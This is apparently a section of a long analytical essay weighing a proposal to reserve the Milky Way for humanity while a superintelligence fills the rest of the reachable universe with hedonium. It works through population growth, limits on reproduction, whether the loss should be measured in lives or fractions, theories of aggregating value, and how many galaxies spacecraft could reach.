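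If the Milky Way could run 2.5 × 10³⁶ uploads, a population of 8 billion would have to double 88 times to fill it. The first 50 doublings would fill the Solar System, and only 38 more would fill the galaxy (own calculation). How long this takes depends on the doubling time, which Hanson has estimated in two ways.

His first estimate, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, extrapolates from history. Human numbers doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. The two transitions made growth roughly 250 and 60 times faster. If machines with human abilities brought another transition of that size, he writes, the economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives 22 days (own calculation), so his range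 is faster than his own ratios imply. Two past transitions are also thin evidence for the size of a third. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine's opening was too bold. His last draft had said the change "may" come, but the printed version has "I expect".

The other estimate rests on a mechanism that Hanson describes in an article for Angle Journal (2015). Factories today can make machines quickly, but nobody can produce skilled workers quickly, so each additional machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less to output. If factories could also make the workers, by building computers that run copies of them, labour would grow as fast as capital and this limit on growth would disappear. Hanson thinks such an economy might double in a month, a week or even less. This argument is better than the historical one, but it depends on how fast automated factories could build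 more factories, which nobody knows.

The table converts doubling times into dates for uploads (own calculations). The last column ignores the speed of light.

| Doubling time | Solar System full | Milky Way full, if distance were no obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years (1 per cent a year) | 3,500 years | 6,100 years |
| 15 years (the industrial economy) | 750 years | 1,320 years |
| 1 year | 50 years | 88 years |
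| 1 month | 4.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 1 week | 1 year | 1.7 years |

Light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star. Uploads that doubled every month would fill the Solar System by the time the first of them got there, and later uploads would have to wait for room. Karnofsky estimates that monthly doubling could last at most 20 years, because after that the economy would have outgrown the galaxy's atoms. The speed of light sets a much tighter limit, since light can reach only about 130 stars in 20 years, which is room for 57 doublings, or less than five years' growth at that pace (own calculation).

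Hanson, like Bostrom and colleagues, expects unchecked growth to leave little for each member. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), most brain emulations ("ems") earn close to subsistence wages and work most of the time, and many are temporary copies deleted after a short task. He expects biological humans to retire and live comfortably on their investments. Bostrom defends the preserve as a place where people could thrive. A Milky Way filling with such workers would stop being that long before every star was in use, even though it would still literally be a human domain.

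### Whether people will go on multiplying

Actual population growth is already below the 1 per cent used above and is falling. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly by 2100, and it put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that the population will not level off after the peak. Once the world's women average fewer than two children each, every generation is smaller than the one before, and nothing automatically raises the birth rate again. If the average were 1.5 children, a population of 10 billion would shrink to 100 million in about four centuries (own calculation, with 30 years to a generation). Spears and Geruso regard this as a loss and would like the population to stabilize instead.

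Humanity on that path would have room to spare even on Earth. The usual reply is that the average hides the fast-growing groups, which matter most in the long run. An opinion piece on Science 2.0 makes this point about space, arguing that such groups would settle most of the planets if nobody regulated colonization. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that grows at 2 per cent a year while everyone else declines at 1 per cent. The total population falls for about 210 years, to 1.5 billion, and then rises again. The group becomes a majority after about 230 years and outgrows even a frontier moving at light speed after about 1,230 (own calculation). Jason Collins and Lionel Page made a related argument about ordinary demography in 2019. People from large families tend to have larger families themselves, and when Collins and Page included this tendency in a population model, fertility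 in low-birth countries rose again instead of settling at a low level.

The rejoinder holds only if a group keeps enough of its children as well as having many. A community whose women average six children shrinks if more than about 65 per cent of those children leave and adopt their neighbours' habits (own calculation). Groups also change from within. Birth rates in French-speaking Quebec were among the highest in the industrial world for generations, then fell below replacement in little more than a decade. A post on the blog Unenumerated (2009) makes the more general point that culture may keep changing faster than genes can adapt to it, so that each new way of life undoes whatever selection has achieved. The post also gives the reply that ideas compete and spread too, and that computerized minds might reproduce as fast as culture changes.

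A commenter in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a discussion of Hanson's forecasts, objects that people have predicted overpopulation since Malthus and kept being wrong. For the next century or two, the projections of decline are the better guide. Over the billions of years that Bostrom has in mind, the selection argument is stronger, because permanent decline would require every group in every star system to keep having few children, and one lasting exception is enough to prevent it. The projections are also of very little use for predicting the number of uploads, because parents give up years of time and income to raise children, and copying removes most of that burden.

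Even if nobody died, humanity would fit in the Milky Way for ten billion years as long as couples averaged no more than two children. In a passage that appears in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), Carl Sagan and William Newman wrote that a society of immortals must control its numbers more strictly than a society of mortals, which is true on a single planet. But with two children per couple, births would stay near today's 130 million a year, and the population would grow by that constant number instead of by a percentage. After ten billion years there would be about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ people, or 0.05 per cent of what the Milky Way could support (own calculation).

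### Caps, allotments and moving borders

Some limit on reproduction would thus be needed, because a larger domain would not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps with permit quotas or by making prospective parents post a bond that covers the child's needs. They think similar rules for digital minds could be just as acceptable. Hanson doubts that such rules would work for minds that can be copied cheaply, because without "global and draconian enforcement" the profits would create a black market. Enforcement would be a serious problem for rival states on one planet, but a smaller one in Bostrom's scenario, where a superintelligence already guards the border. The inhabitants might still object to having that superintelligence count their children.

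A cap on the total population permanently fixes the share of reachable stars that people need. With k people per star and R reachable stars, a cap of N people needs a share of N ÷ (k × R). If R is 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, a cap of 10¹⁵ biological people, at ten billion per star, would need 100,000 stars, which is a share of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³. A cap high enough to fill the Milky Way would need a share of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (own calculations). A cap also limits births. If ten billion people lived for 10,000 years each, they could have only a million babies a year among them.

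Giving each person now alive an allotment that their descendants must divide among themselves would also fix humanity's share, without anyone having to police births. One star each would take about 3 per cent of the Milky Way. A person whose descendants multiplied at 1 per cent a year would fill their star in about 2,300 years (own calculation), while a neighbour's line might still have a star to itself. High-fertility families would crowd only themselves, which answers the selection argument, but the crowding would fall on children who did not choose their parents. Extreme crowding could also coexist with extreme wealth. Another commenter in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* observes of Hanson's forecast that one person with half the world's income could preserve much of nature even if everyone else lived at subsistence.

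Giving every newborn an allotment has the opposite effect. At one star each and 1 per cent growth, people would claim the whole Milky Way within about 340 years and all 10²⁰ reachable stars within about 2,330 (own calculation). Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem with a universal basic income that includes digital minds. As the minds multiply, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to live on. They add that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person. An allotment rule would have to settle this, because the answer decides whether copying a mind creates a new claim.

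A border could also move outward as the population grows. If it moves at a fraction f of the speed of the machines' frontier, the domain ends up with about f³ of everything the machines reach, provided that ships on both sides regain their speed at each stop. A border moving at half the machines' speed would take an eighth of the total, which is more than the tenth that Forethought's definition of a near-best future allows. To stay within a tenth, it would have to move at less than 46 per cent of their speed (own calculation). Machines would also have to leave the matter in the border's path unconverted, or give it up later. A border moving at a hundredth of the machines' speed would eventually enclose only a millionth of everything they reached, but that is still between 4 and 400 times the Milky Way's share. Its inhabitants would still have to limit births to what the expanding sphere could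 support.

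## The case for counting the loss in lives and not in fractions

The estimates so far express the loss from setting aside a human domain as a share of the reachable universe, whether the domain's border is fixed or expanding. Losing one galaxy looks minor by that measure because there are so many others. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the other galaxies have no bearing on the size of the loss.

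In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström imagines Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligence and choosing between a world that is all hedonium and one that is all hedonium except for the Milky Way. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so he argues that only what happens in the Milky Way can count for or against the choice. If the Milky Way preserve would hold 10²⁴ thriving beings for trillions of years, and hedonium would have supported 10⁴⁵ even happier beings for about as long, then choosing the preserve would be worse than every other immoral act committed on Earth, "by many many orders of magnitude". He doesn't see how that choice could be consistent with placing great weight on morality.

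In a footnote, Häggström compares the appeal to fractions to justifying a murder on the grounds that over seven billion other people are still alive. One death among 8.2 billion people removes about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity, while one galaxy out of Bostrom's hundred billion is 10⁻¹¹ of the total (own calculation). Anyone who thinks the loss of a galaxy is negligible because the fraction is so small has to explain why killing one person is a serious crime when that fraction is only 12 times larger.

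A hedonistic utilitarian can't answer that a murder victim exists and has a right not to be killed, whereas the hedonium minds will never exist if nobody makes them. Most people would give that answer, and it is a good one in general, but Bostrom's scenario supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. The theory treats pleasure that never happens as a loss, whatever the reason. Bostrom made a similar point in calculations from 2003. He called a view aggregative if it does not count one person's welfare for less just because many other happy people exist. The fractional defence of the preserve discounts the Milky Way's potential in exactly that way.

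Häggström still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve. He admits that he too might fall for the argument he has just condemned if he faced the choice. He objects only to Bostrom's claim that someone who keeps the Milky Way can still give great weight to morality.

The objection depends on what "great weight" means. Someone who gives up all but one of a hundred billion galaxies for morality's sake seems to give morality great weight. But if the Milky Way were the only galaxy within reach, a person who judged each star on its own merits would reserve as many stars for humans as before, perhaps the whole galaxy, and might give up nothing for morality's sake. A person who would reserve less in the smaller universe is letting the number of other galaxies determine how much to take from this one, and that needs a justification. Bostrom could avoid the problem by saying that humanity's first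 galaxy matters more to him than 10⁴⁵ happy minds do. That position would be consistent, but it would be based on the worth of human lives and not on the fraction of galaxies given up.

### How many lives a galaxy displaces

Häggström's numbers are illustrations, and estimates based on starlight give different ones. In 2003, Bostrom calculated how many lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion biological people or 10²⁵ uploads per star, it could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸ uploads. If a life lasts a century, that many lives are lost in each century of delay, which is more than 10¹³ biological lives or about 10²⁹ upload lives every second. Bostrom also mentions an estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but he doesn't rely on it because it assumes that a civilization could use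 all the wasted energy.

The same arithmetic applies to a preserve, which in effect delays the use of one galaxy for as long as it lasts. The Milky Way has about a fortieth of the stars that Bostrom gives the supercluster, so keeping computers out of it would lose 2.5 × 10³⁶ upload lives per century, or 8 × 10²⁶ per second (own calculation). The loss each second would be 8 × 10¹⁵ times the number of people who have ever lived, which is about 10¹¹, less whatever lives the preserve itself supported. A hedonist should consider this an underestimate, since hedonium would turn energy into pleasure more efficiently than uploads of ordinary people.

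Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, independently estimates the galaxy's capacity. He assumes that digital minds use 1 per cent of the starlight and need 20 watts each, as a human brain does. That gives about 10²³ minds per star and 10³⁴ in the Milky Way at any one time. Over the galaxy's whole future, he arrives at about 10⁴⁵ digital lives, the same figure as Häggström's. But Häggström describes populations that last for trillions of years, so he needs all 10⁴⁵ to be alive at once, 10¹¹ times more than Newberry's estimate allows.

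Newberry's estimates of how many biological people could exist are far higher than Bostrom's. He starts from 11 billion people on Earth and assumes that the Sun's whole output could support about two billion times as many, or 2 × 10¹⁹. He estimates that the Milky Way could support 10²⁵ biological people, but this must be a slip, because 2 × 10¹⁹ people around each of 10¹¹ stars is 2 × 10³⁰ (own calculation). The table uses the corrected number.

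| Estimate | Living in the preserve at one time | Minds the same galaxy could run on computers | Minds displaced per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häggström's illustration | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | 10²¹ |
| Bostrom's figures per star | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Newberry's inputs | 2 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 5,000 |

The last column varies by a factor of about 10¹⁷, but every row supports Häggström's conclusion, because a hedonist would regret displacing even 5,000 happy minds for each inhabitant. Much of the variation comes from how the inhabitants live. If they were uploads who filled the galaxy, they would displace hardly anyone, and the hedonist could complain only that they were less happy than minds designed for pleasure.

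All of these counts treat a life that nobody creates as a loss. Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who has obligations only to people who exist now or will exist later. On this view, human extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, and the absence of future people does not make it worse. Such a utilitarian would have little reason to hesitate over the preserve, since turning the Milky Way into hedonium would kill everyone alive for the sake of minds that have no claim to be created.

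### When the fraction is the right measure

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) defends counting the loss in fractions. The affectable universe is everything that a light signal sent from Earth now could ever reach, and each year of delay shrinks its volume by about one part in five billion. Ord says that the absolute loss, thousands of stars every second, is beyond normal comprehension, but "for most purposes it is the relative scale that matters". A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved spacecraft speed, humanity's chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what people achieve in each galaxy by even one part in five billion.

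The reason is that the expected value of the future is a product. Let p be the chance of success, N the number of galaxies reached and v the value achieved in each, so that the expected value is

p × N × v

An equal proportional gain in any one of these offsets a small proportional loss in another, however large N is. Ord could have made a stronger case for faster ships, because the volume they reach grows with the cube of their speed. Raising their speed by one part in five billion would raise N by three parts in five billion (own calculation).

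Counting lives gives the same answer as counting fractions. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. If each could support 10⁴⁵ lives over its whole future, the total is 2 × 10⁵⁵ lives, and a preserve of one average galaxy gives up 10⁴⁵ of them. A plan that raises the chance of success by one part in 20 billion gains 10⁴⁵ lives in expectation, which equals the loss (own calculation). The fraction is the number of lives divided by the total, and dividing both sides of a comparison by the same total doesn't change which is larger. Bostrom reasoned this way in 2003, after estimating enormous losses for each second of delay. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

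Ord's argument needs a compensating gain, though, and Häggström's scenario has none. The programmer has almost finished, the machine will work with or without the preserve, and the preserve does not improve what happens elsewhere. Because the fraction lost is small, a hedonist would need only a small gain to justify the preserve, but with no gain at all it is just a loss of 10⁴⁵ lives.

Which measure decides the question therefore depends largely on when people choose. Before anyone builds the superintelligence, promising a preserve might win over opponents or prevent a war, and the promise would be worth making if it helped by one part in 20 billion. Once the superintelligence works, the hedonist has nothing to gain from the promise and could create 10⁴⁵ happy lives by breaking it. People who want the preserve should not rely on allies who support it only for tactical reasons. They would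 be safer if the superintelligence's goal included the exception and nobody could edit that goal afterward.

The preserve could also easily make the hedonist's project one part in 20 billion less likely to succeed, which would double the expected loss from the preserve. Free people in the Milky Way might build a rival superintelligence, or decide after a million years that they want the neighbouring galaxies too. Bostrom's tactical argument works only if the preserve helps more than it hurts, and the small size of the fraction is not evidence that it does.

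### Whether value adds up across galaxies

Häggström's objection also assumes that value is separable. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define a theory of value as separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. In Häggström's case, X is the hedonium in the Milky Way, Y is the people in the preserve, and Z is the hedonium everywhere else, which exists either way. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, is separable because Z contributes the same amount to both sums.

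Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, is not separable. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate how it differs from total utilitarianism with a world of 10¹⁰ people who each have a welfare of 1. Someone can either raise them all to 2 or add new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers to add people if more than about 6.7 billion can be added (own calculation). An average utilitarian always prefers to improve the existing lives, because that raises the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 keeps it below 1.5.

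If Häggström's numbers held in every galaxy, an average utilitarian would still convert the Milky Way but would barely care. Converting everything gives a population of 2 × 10⁵⁵ equally happy minds. The preserve replaces 10⁴⁵ of them with 10²⁴ less happy beings, which lowers the average by only 5 × 10⁻³² of the difference in happiness between the two groups (own calculation). Removing minds of average happiness leaves the average unchanged, so the whole loss comes from the lower happiness of the beings in the preserve.

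But Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism starts to behave like an additive theory when the unaffected population is large enough. The average welfare of the whole world equals

z + (T − z × n) ÷ (n + m)

where m is the number of unaffected beings and z their average welfare, while n and T are the number and total welfare of those whom the choice creates. When m is enormous, n hardly changes the denominator, so the best option is the one with the highest T − z × n. Each new being therefore counts for its welfare minus z. If nearly everyone else is hedonium, a hedonium mind in the Milky Way counts for nothing. If the wider universe holds far more beings with ordinary lives, z falls to their level, and 10⁴⁵ hedonium minds add up to an immense good again. So an average utilitarian can't know how much the preserve costs without knowing who lives beyond the region that humanity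 can affect.

Another way to reject separability is to hold that an extra galaxy of happy lives adds less value when billions of galaxies are already full. If the value of hedonium rose with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, losing one out of 20 billion would remove 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total value instead of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ (own calculation). Diversity plausibly has diminishing returns of this kind, since a large universe may eventually run out of new kinds of life. Bostrom discussed diversity in 2003 and thought that it changed little. If a significant part of what is good still grows in proportion to the number of lives, a loss on this scale is enormous.

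Value might also have an upper limit. Forethought distinguishes a limit on the value of the whole universe from a limit on the difference humanity makes to it. The first kind of limit hardly helps Bostrom. The universe probably extends far beyond what humanity can affect and may contain countless other civilizations, so everything people do would change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a smooth curve approaching the limit is almost straight. Each galaxy then adds nearly as much value as the one before it, and Häggström is right for practical purposes to ignore the other galaxies.

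A low limit on the value humanity can add would change the answer. Suppose a flourishing civilization around a single star achieves more than half of that limit. Filling 20 billion galaxies with hedonium would then achieve almost all of it, and so would filling one galaxy fewer, so Häggström and Bostrom would have almost nothing to disagree about. Forethought thinks views of this kind have serious problems. One is that they can reject an option that is at least as likely as its rival to reach any given level of overall goodness, and more likely to reach some levels. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that an upper limit on value is not a good enough reason to care only about whether humanity avoids catastrophe.

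A low limit might make the preserve more objectionable, for a different reason. Forethought thinks it more natural to apply the limit to good things and bad things separately and then combine the results. If one star's worth of flourishing counts for half of all the good that humanity can do, and goods and bads are on the same scale, then one star's worth of misery cancels that half. The preserve has 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, and terrible lives around one of them could outweigh anything the Milky Way's hedonium would have added. Supporters of the preserve would have to guarantee that, for billions of years, no world in the galaxy would go badly wrong, and a free humanity may not be able to guarantee that.

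### What the fraction is a fraction of

Dividing by the best achievable outcome is harmless within a single moral theory, because the units are arbitrary, but it causes problems when someone has to weigh one theory against another, or against human interests, as Bostrom does. Forethought gives an example from the 1920s, when cosmologists began to learn that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone who had been weighing moral theories by setting the best possible future equal to 1 on each would then have had to give theories with no upper limit on value less than a billionth of their former weight in choices of a known size. Forethought calls that absurd. Häggström could make the same objection to a defence of the preserve that grows stronger each time astronomers find more galaxies.

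Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, takes the reasoning further and asks whether even the whole reachable universe is too small to care about. Physicists once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the current best guess is a finite total of around 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagines a deal between Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, made when a small universe and a vastly larger one seemed equally likely. Tom would give Eve his million dollars if the universe turned out to be small, and Eve would give Tom 100,000 dollars if it turned out to be vastly larger. Tom accepts these poor odds because each dollar could do much more good in the larger universe.

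Dai then applies this to one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In a model by Bostrom and Ord, the theories are like delegates in a parliament, with seats in proportion to their probability, and they bargain over what the person does. The total utilitarian delegates would have traded their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Since we seem to live in the small one, the person should perhaps act as if the trade had happened and stop worrying about wasted galaxies. Value still adds up without limit for Tom and for the delegates, but they lose their influence here through bargaining. The same bargain would excuse a human domain of any size.

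The argument's weak point is that nobody made the deal. Dai doubted the conclusion from the start, and in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* he grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. It is still a problem for anyone who defends the preserve only by the fraction it takes up. If a hundred billion other galaxies make the Milky Way negligible, a large enough possible universe makes all of those galaxies negligible too, so the defender needs a reason to measure the fraction only against what humanity can reach.

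## How many galaxies can be reached

Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion galaxies refers to the observable universe. Ships can reach far fewer, because the expansion of space has been speeding up for about six billion years.

### How far light can still travel

Cosmologists track the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t divided by its size today. When a reaches 2, any two galaxies not held together by gravity will be twice as far apart as they are now. Dividing the distance between two such galaxies by the scale factor gives their comoving distance, which stays almost constant, so distant galaxies can be mapped at nearly fixed positions. Galaxies and small groups such as the Local Group don't expand, because gravity holds them together.

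Light passes through the space around it at the same speed, c, at all times, but it makes less and less progress on the map. Once a is 2, each light-year it crosses moves it only half a light-year further in comoving terms. In a short time dt it covers c × dt ÷ a(t), and the farthest it can ever get is the sum of these steps from now (t₀) onwards:

D = c × ∫ dt ÷ a(t), from t₀ to ∞

Ord expects lengths eventually to double every 12 billion years. At that rate, light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years of the map in the first 12 billion years and half the previous distance in each 12 billion years after that, so the total would never pass 17.3 billion light-years (own calculation). The real limit is slightly lower because the expansion rate is still a little above its long-run value. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light-years. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication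 within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets 16.6 billion from nearly the same measurements.

The cosmologist Tamara Davis (2026) explains in *The Expanding Universe* that this kind of limit, called an event horizon, exists only if the expansion accelerates. In a universe of ordinary matter alone, the scale factor a would grow in proportion to t^(2/3), the steps would shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite, and light would eventually reach every galaxy.

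A signal sent at the speed of light can reach some galaxies that are already receding faster than light. The gap between the signal and such a galaxy grows at first, but the expansion also carries the signal away from Earth, so the signal can recede from Earth faster than light too and may catch up. Ord points out that many writers mistakenly put the limit at 14.4 billion light-years, the distance at which galaxies now recede at the speed of light. About a third of the volume that light can still reach lies beyond that distance (own calculation).

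Ord calculates the number of galaxies from an estimated density of 0.0009 per cubic million light-years. This gives about 17.5 billion in the affectable universe, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, because its light has been travelling since the Big Bang, when everything was closer together. At the same density it contains about 400 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of which are still within reach, since (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³ is 0.045.

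So Bostrom's figure is at least five times too high. If the observable universe held only a hundred billion galaxies, about 4.5 billion of them would be affectable. At Ord's density, a light signal could reach a hundred billion galaxies only if it had left more than eight billion years ago, before the Sun existed (own calculations).

### Travelling slower than light

A ship that travels at a constant fraction f of the speed of light gets f times as far as light does. The number of galaxies grows with the cube of the distance, so the ship can reach f³ × 20 billion of them. Halving its speed cuts the number it can reach by seven-eighths.

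Keeping up a constant speed takes effort, because expansion slows anything that coasts. The physicist Jeremy Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, treats the effect as a kind of friction. If v is the ship's speed as a fraction of c, measured against the galaxies it is passing, then

a × v ÷ √(1 − v²)

stays the same throughout the flight. A ship launched at half the speed of light starts with a value of 0.577. When space has doubled in size, about 11 billion years from now, the ship's speed will have dropped to 28 per cent of light speed. A ship launched at 99 per cent will still be doing 96 per cent at that point (own calculations). For slow ships, coasting roughly halves the distance they can ever cover, which cuts the number of galaxies to about an eighth.

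In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that launching small von Neumann probes directly at every reachable galaxy would take only hours of the Sun's energy output. Probes launched at 50 per cent of light speed and left to coast would travel 4 billion light-years and reach 116 million galaxies. Their range would be 7.6 billion light-years at 80 per cent and 13.3 billion at 99 per cent. The table compares these galaxy counts with those from Ord's constant-speed rule. The shares and constant-speed counts are this report's own calculations.

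| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies at constant speed | Share of one galaxy | Galaxies for coasting probes | Share of one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | | |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 116 million | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80% | 10 billion | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 762 million | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 99% | 19 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.13 billion | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100% | 20 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | | |

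At half the speed of light, the two counts differ by a factor of about 22. Coasting accounts for a factor of 7. Another factor of 2.5 comes from the density of galaxies, because Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies and estimate that the observable universe contains 170 billion of them. The remaining factor of 1.2 comes from the older measurements of the universe's expansion they used. With Ord's density and measurements, coasting probes would reach about 350 million galaxies at 50 per cent of the speed of light and 13 billion at 99 per cent (own calculations).

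The constant-speed figures are the better guide to what a determined expansion could do. Ord suggests breaking the journey into shorter trips and speeding up again at the start of each. Olson makes the same assumption for settlers who launch new ships from every galaxy they reach. He cites simulations in which the frontier advances at a nearly constant speed for a wide range of speeds and hop lengths. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights, since a zigzag path takes longer than a straight line. But they also estimate that machines could build a Dyson swarm out of the planet Mercury in about 31 years. Stops of a few decades would add little to flights of millions of years, and at half the speed of light they would multiply the number of reachable galaxies by seven.

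How fast probes could go depends largely on how they stop. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram machine carrying its own braking fuel. To slow it from half the speed of light with a fission rocket, the launch mass would be about 31 tonnes. To slow it from 80 per cent with fusion, it would be about 14 tonnes. From 99 per cent, it would be about 3 kilograms with antimatter, more than a billion tonnes with fusion, and more than the mass of Jupiter with fission. They admit that their fission figure may be the least conservative part of the design, because it assumes that engineers can extract 90 per cent of the theoretical energy. Probes might also be able to brake without fuel. A magnetic sail could push against the target galaxy's magnetic field, and probes travelling to very distant galaxies would lose most of their speed to the expansion of the universe.

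Physics doesn't rule out human passengers. Heyl calculates that a ship that kept accelerating at the rate of Earth's gravity, then braked at the same rate, could cover 99 per cent of the maximum distance in about a century of the travellers' own time. Time on board would run so slowly that tens of billions of years would pass outside. No known engine could bring a ship so close to the speed of light, so his result removes only the objection that people would not live long enough.

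By the time a fast ship settles a distant galaxy, the expansion of the universe may also have put Earth out of reach of any signal from there. Olson shows that if the frontier moves at a fraction v of light speed, only 1 ÷ (1 + v)³ of the settled volume can ever send a message home. That is half of it at 26 per cent of light speed and an eighth near light speed. This matters to the people in the preserve, who could never find out whether most of the other galaxies had become hedonium or something worse, but not to a hedonist, for whom pleasure counts wherever it occurs. If the bargain covers only galaxies that can report back, there are at most about 2.5 billion of them, and one galaxy's share is at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ (own calculation).

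### A larger galaxy than most

The table treats the Milky Way as an average galaxy, but it is well above average. Most galaxies are small and faint, so finding more of them raises the count without adding much matter. The number of galaxies is therefore a poor measure of resources. The next table compares the Milky Way with the affectable universe on four measures. The powers and the universe's total mass come from Ord, the Milky Way's total mass is a rounded standard estimate of 10¹² Suns, and the shares are this report's own calculations.

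| Measure | Milky Way | Affectable universe | Milky Way's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| All matter, including dark matter | 2 × 10⁴² kg | 3 × 10⁵² kg | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Stars | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Starlight | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 4 × 10⁴⁶ W | 10⁻⁹ |

Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³ for the number of stars, and the table uses the low end because the high end can't be right. He takes the average star to have half the Sun's mass, about 10³⁰ kilograms, so 10²³ stars would weigh 10⁵³ kilograms. That is his total for everything in the affectable universe, including dark energy. He says dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter, which leaves at most 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms for stars, or about 6 × 10²⁰ of them (own calculation). *Cosmic endowment*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives a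 similar figure of 4 × 10²⁰. With that number, the Milky Way holds 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the stars.

Bostrom's star counts are better than his galaxy count. Box 7 of *Superintelligence* gives 6 × 10¹⁸ stars for probes at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ for probes at 99 per cent. Dividing these by Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts gives about 50 billion stars per galaxy in both cases, so he probably multiplied their counts by that number. Coasting probes at those speeds would reach 9 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ stars at the star density implied by Ord's figures, within a factor of two of Bostrom's totals (own calculations).

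The Milky Way has 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ of the reachable stars in Bostrom's total for the higher speed and 4 × 10⁻⁸ in his total for the lower speed. These shares are tiny, but they are about 125 and 4,200 times larger than the one in a hundred billion implied by his galaxy count. For a hedonist, giving up the same share of a year's pleasure would mean losing a third of a millisecond by Bostrom's galaxy count and 1.3 seconds by his lower-speed star total (own calculation).

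The right measure depends on what the machines do with a galaxy. If they live on starlight, the Milky Way is worth more than the table suggests, because it is available from the start. According to Ord, ships travelling at a constant speed get to half of the galaxies within their reach in the first 30 billion years, and to 90 per cent within 60 billion. By then every Sun-like star shining today will have burnt out, though many red dwarfs will still be burning. If the machines can use matter more thoroughly, the delay makes little difference. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy, a far larger share than a star radiates over its life, so a galaxy whose stars have mostly gone dark would still hold nearly all its energy.

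The Milky Way's share would be smallest if machines could gather the gas between galaxies, because its share of all matter is about a quarter of its share of the stars. But Ord thinks it may be impossible to use gas so thinly spread.

### If ships cannot get far

The share rises sharply only if ships are very slow or don't last. A spacecraft starting from Earth's position needs about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light, or 600 kilometres a second, to escape the Milky Way's gravity. Voyager 1, which is leaving the Solar System faster than any other craft, travels at about 17 kilometres a second. If no spacecraft can ever go much faster, the Milky Way is all there is to divide. Reserving it for humanity would then leave no room for hedonium, so Bostrom's compromise would be the same as refusing the hedonist.

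If ships could leave the Milky Way but not the Local Group, there would be 55 galaxies to divide. The Milky Way and Andromeda hold nearly all of the group's stars, so the Milky Way's share is much larger than the 2 per cent it would get from a count of galaxies. Astronomers estimate that Andromeda has roughly one to four times as many stars as the Milky Way, which puts the Milky Way's share between a fifth and a half (own calculation). A hedonist who gave up that share could not call the result nearly as good as having the whole group.

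The Milky Way's share of what ships can reach drops quickly as they travel farther. Ships that averaged 0.4 per cent of light speed could eventually travel 66 million light-years, far enough to reach the Virgo Cluster. The Milky Way has about a fortieth of the stars in the supercluster around Virgo, based on Bostrom's figure. At 2 per cent of light speed, ships could reach about 160,000 galaxies, and one galaxy's share would be 6 × 10⁻⁶ (own calculations). Ord warns that below this speed the result depends on how galaxies are distributed near our own, because matter is evenly spread only over distances of about 300 million light-years or more.

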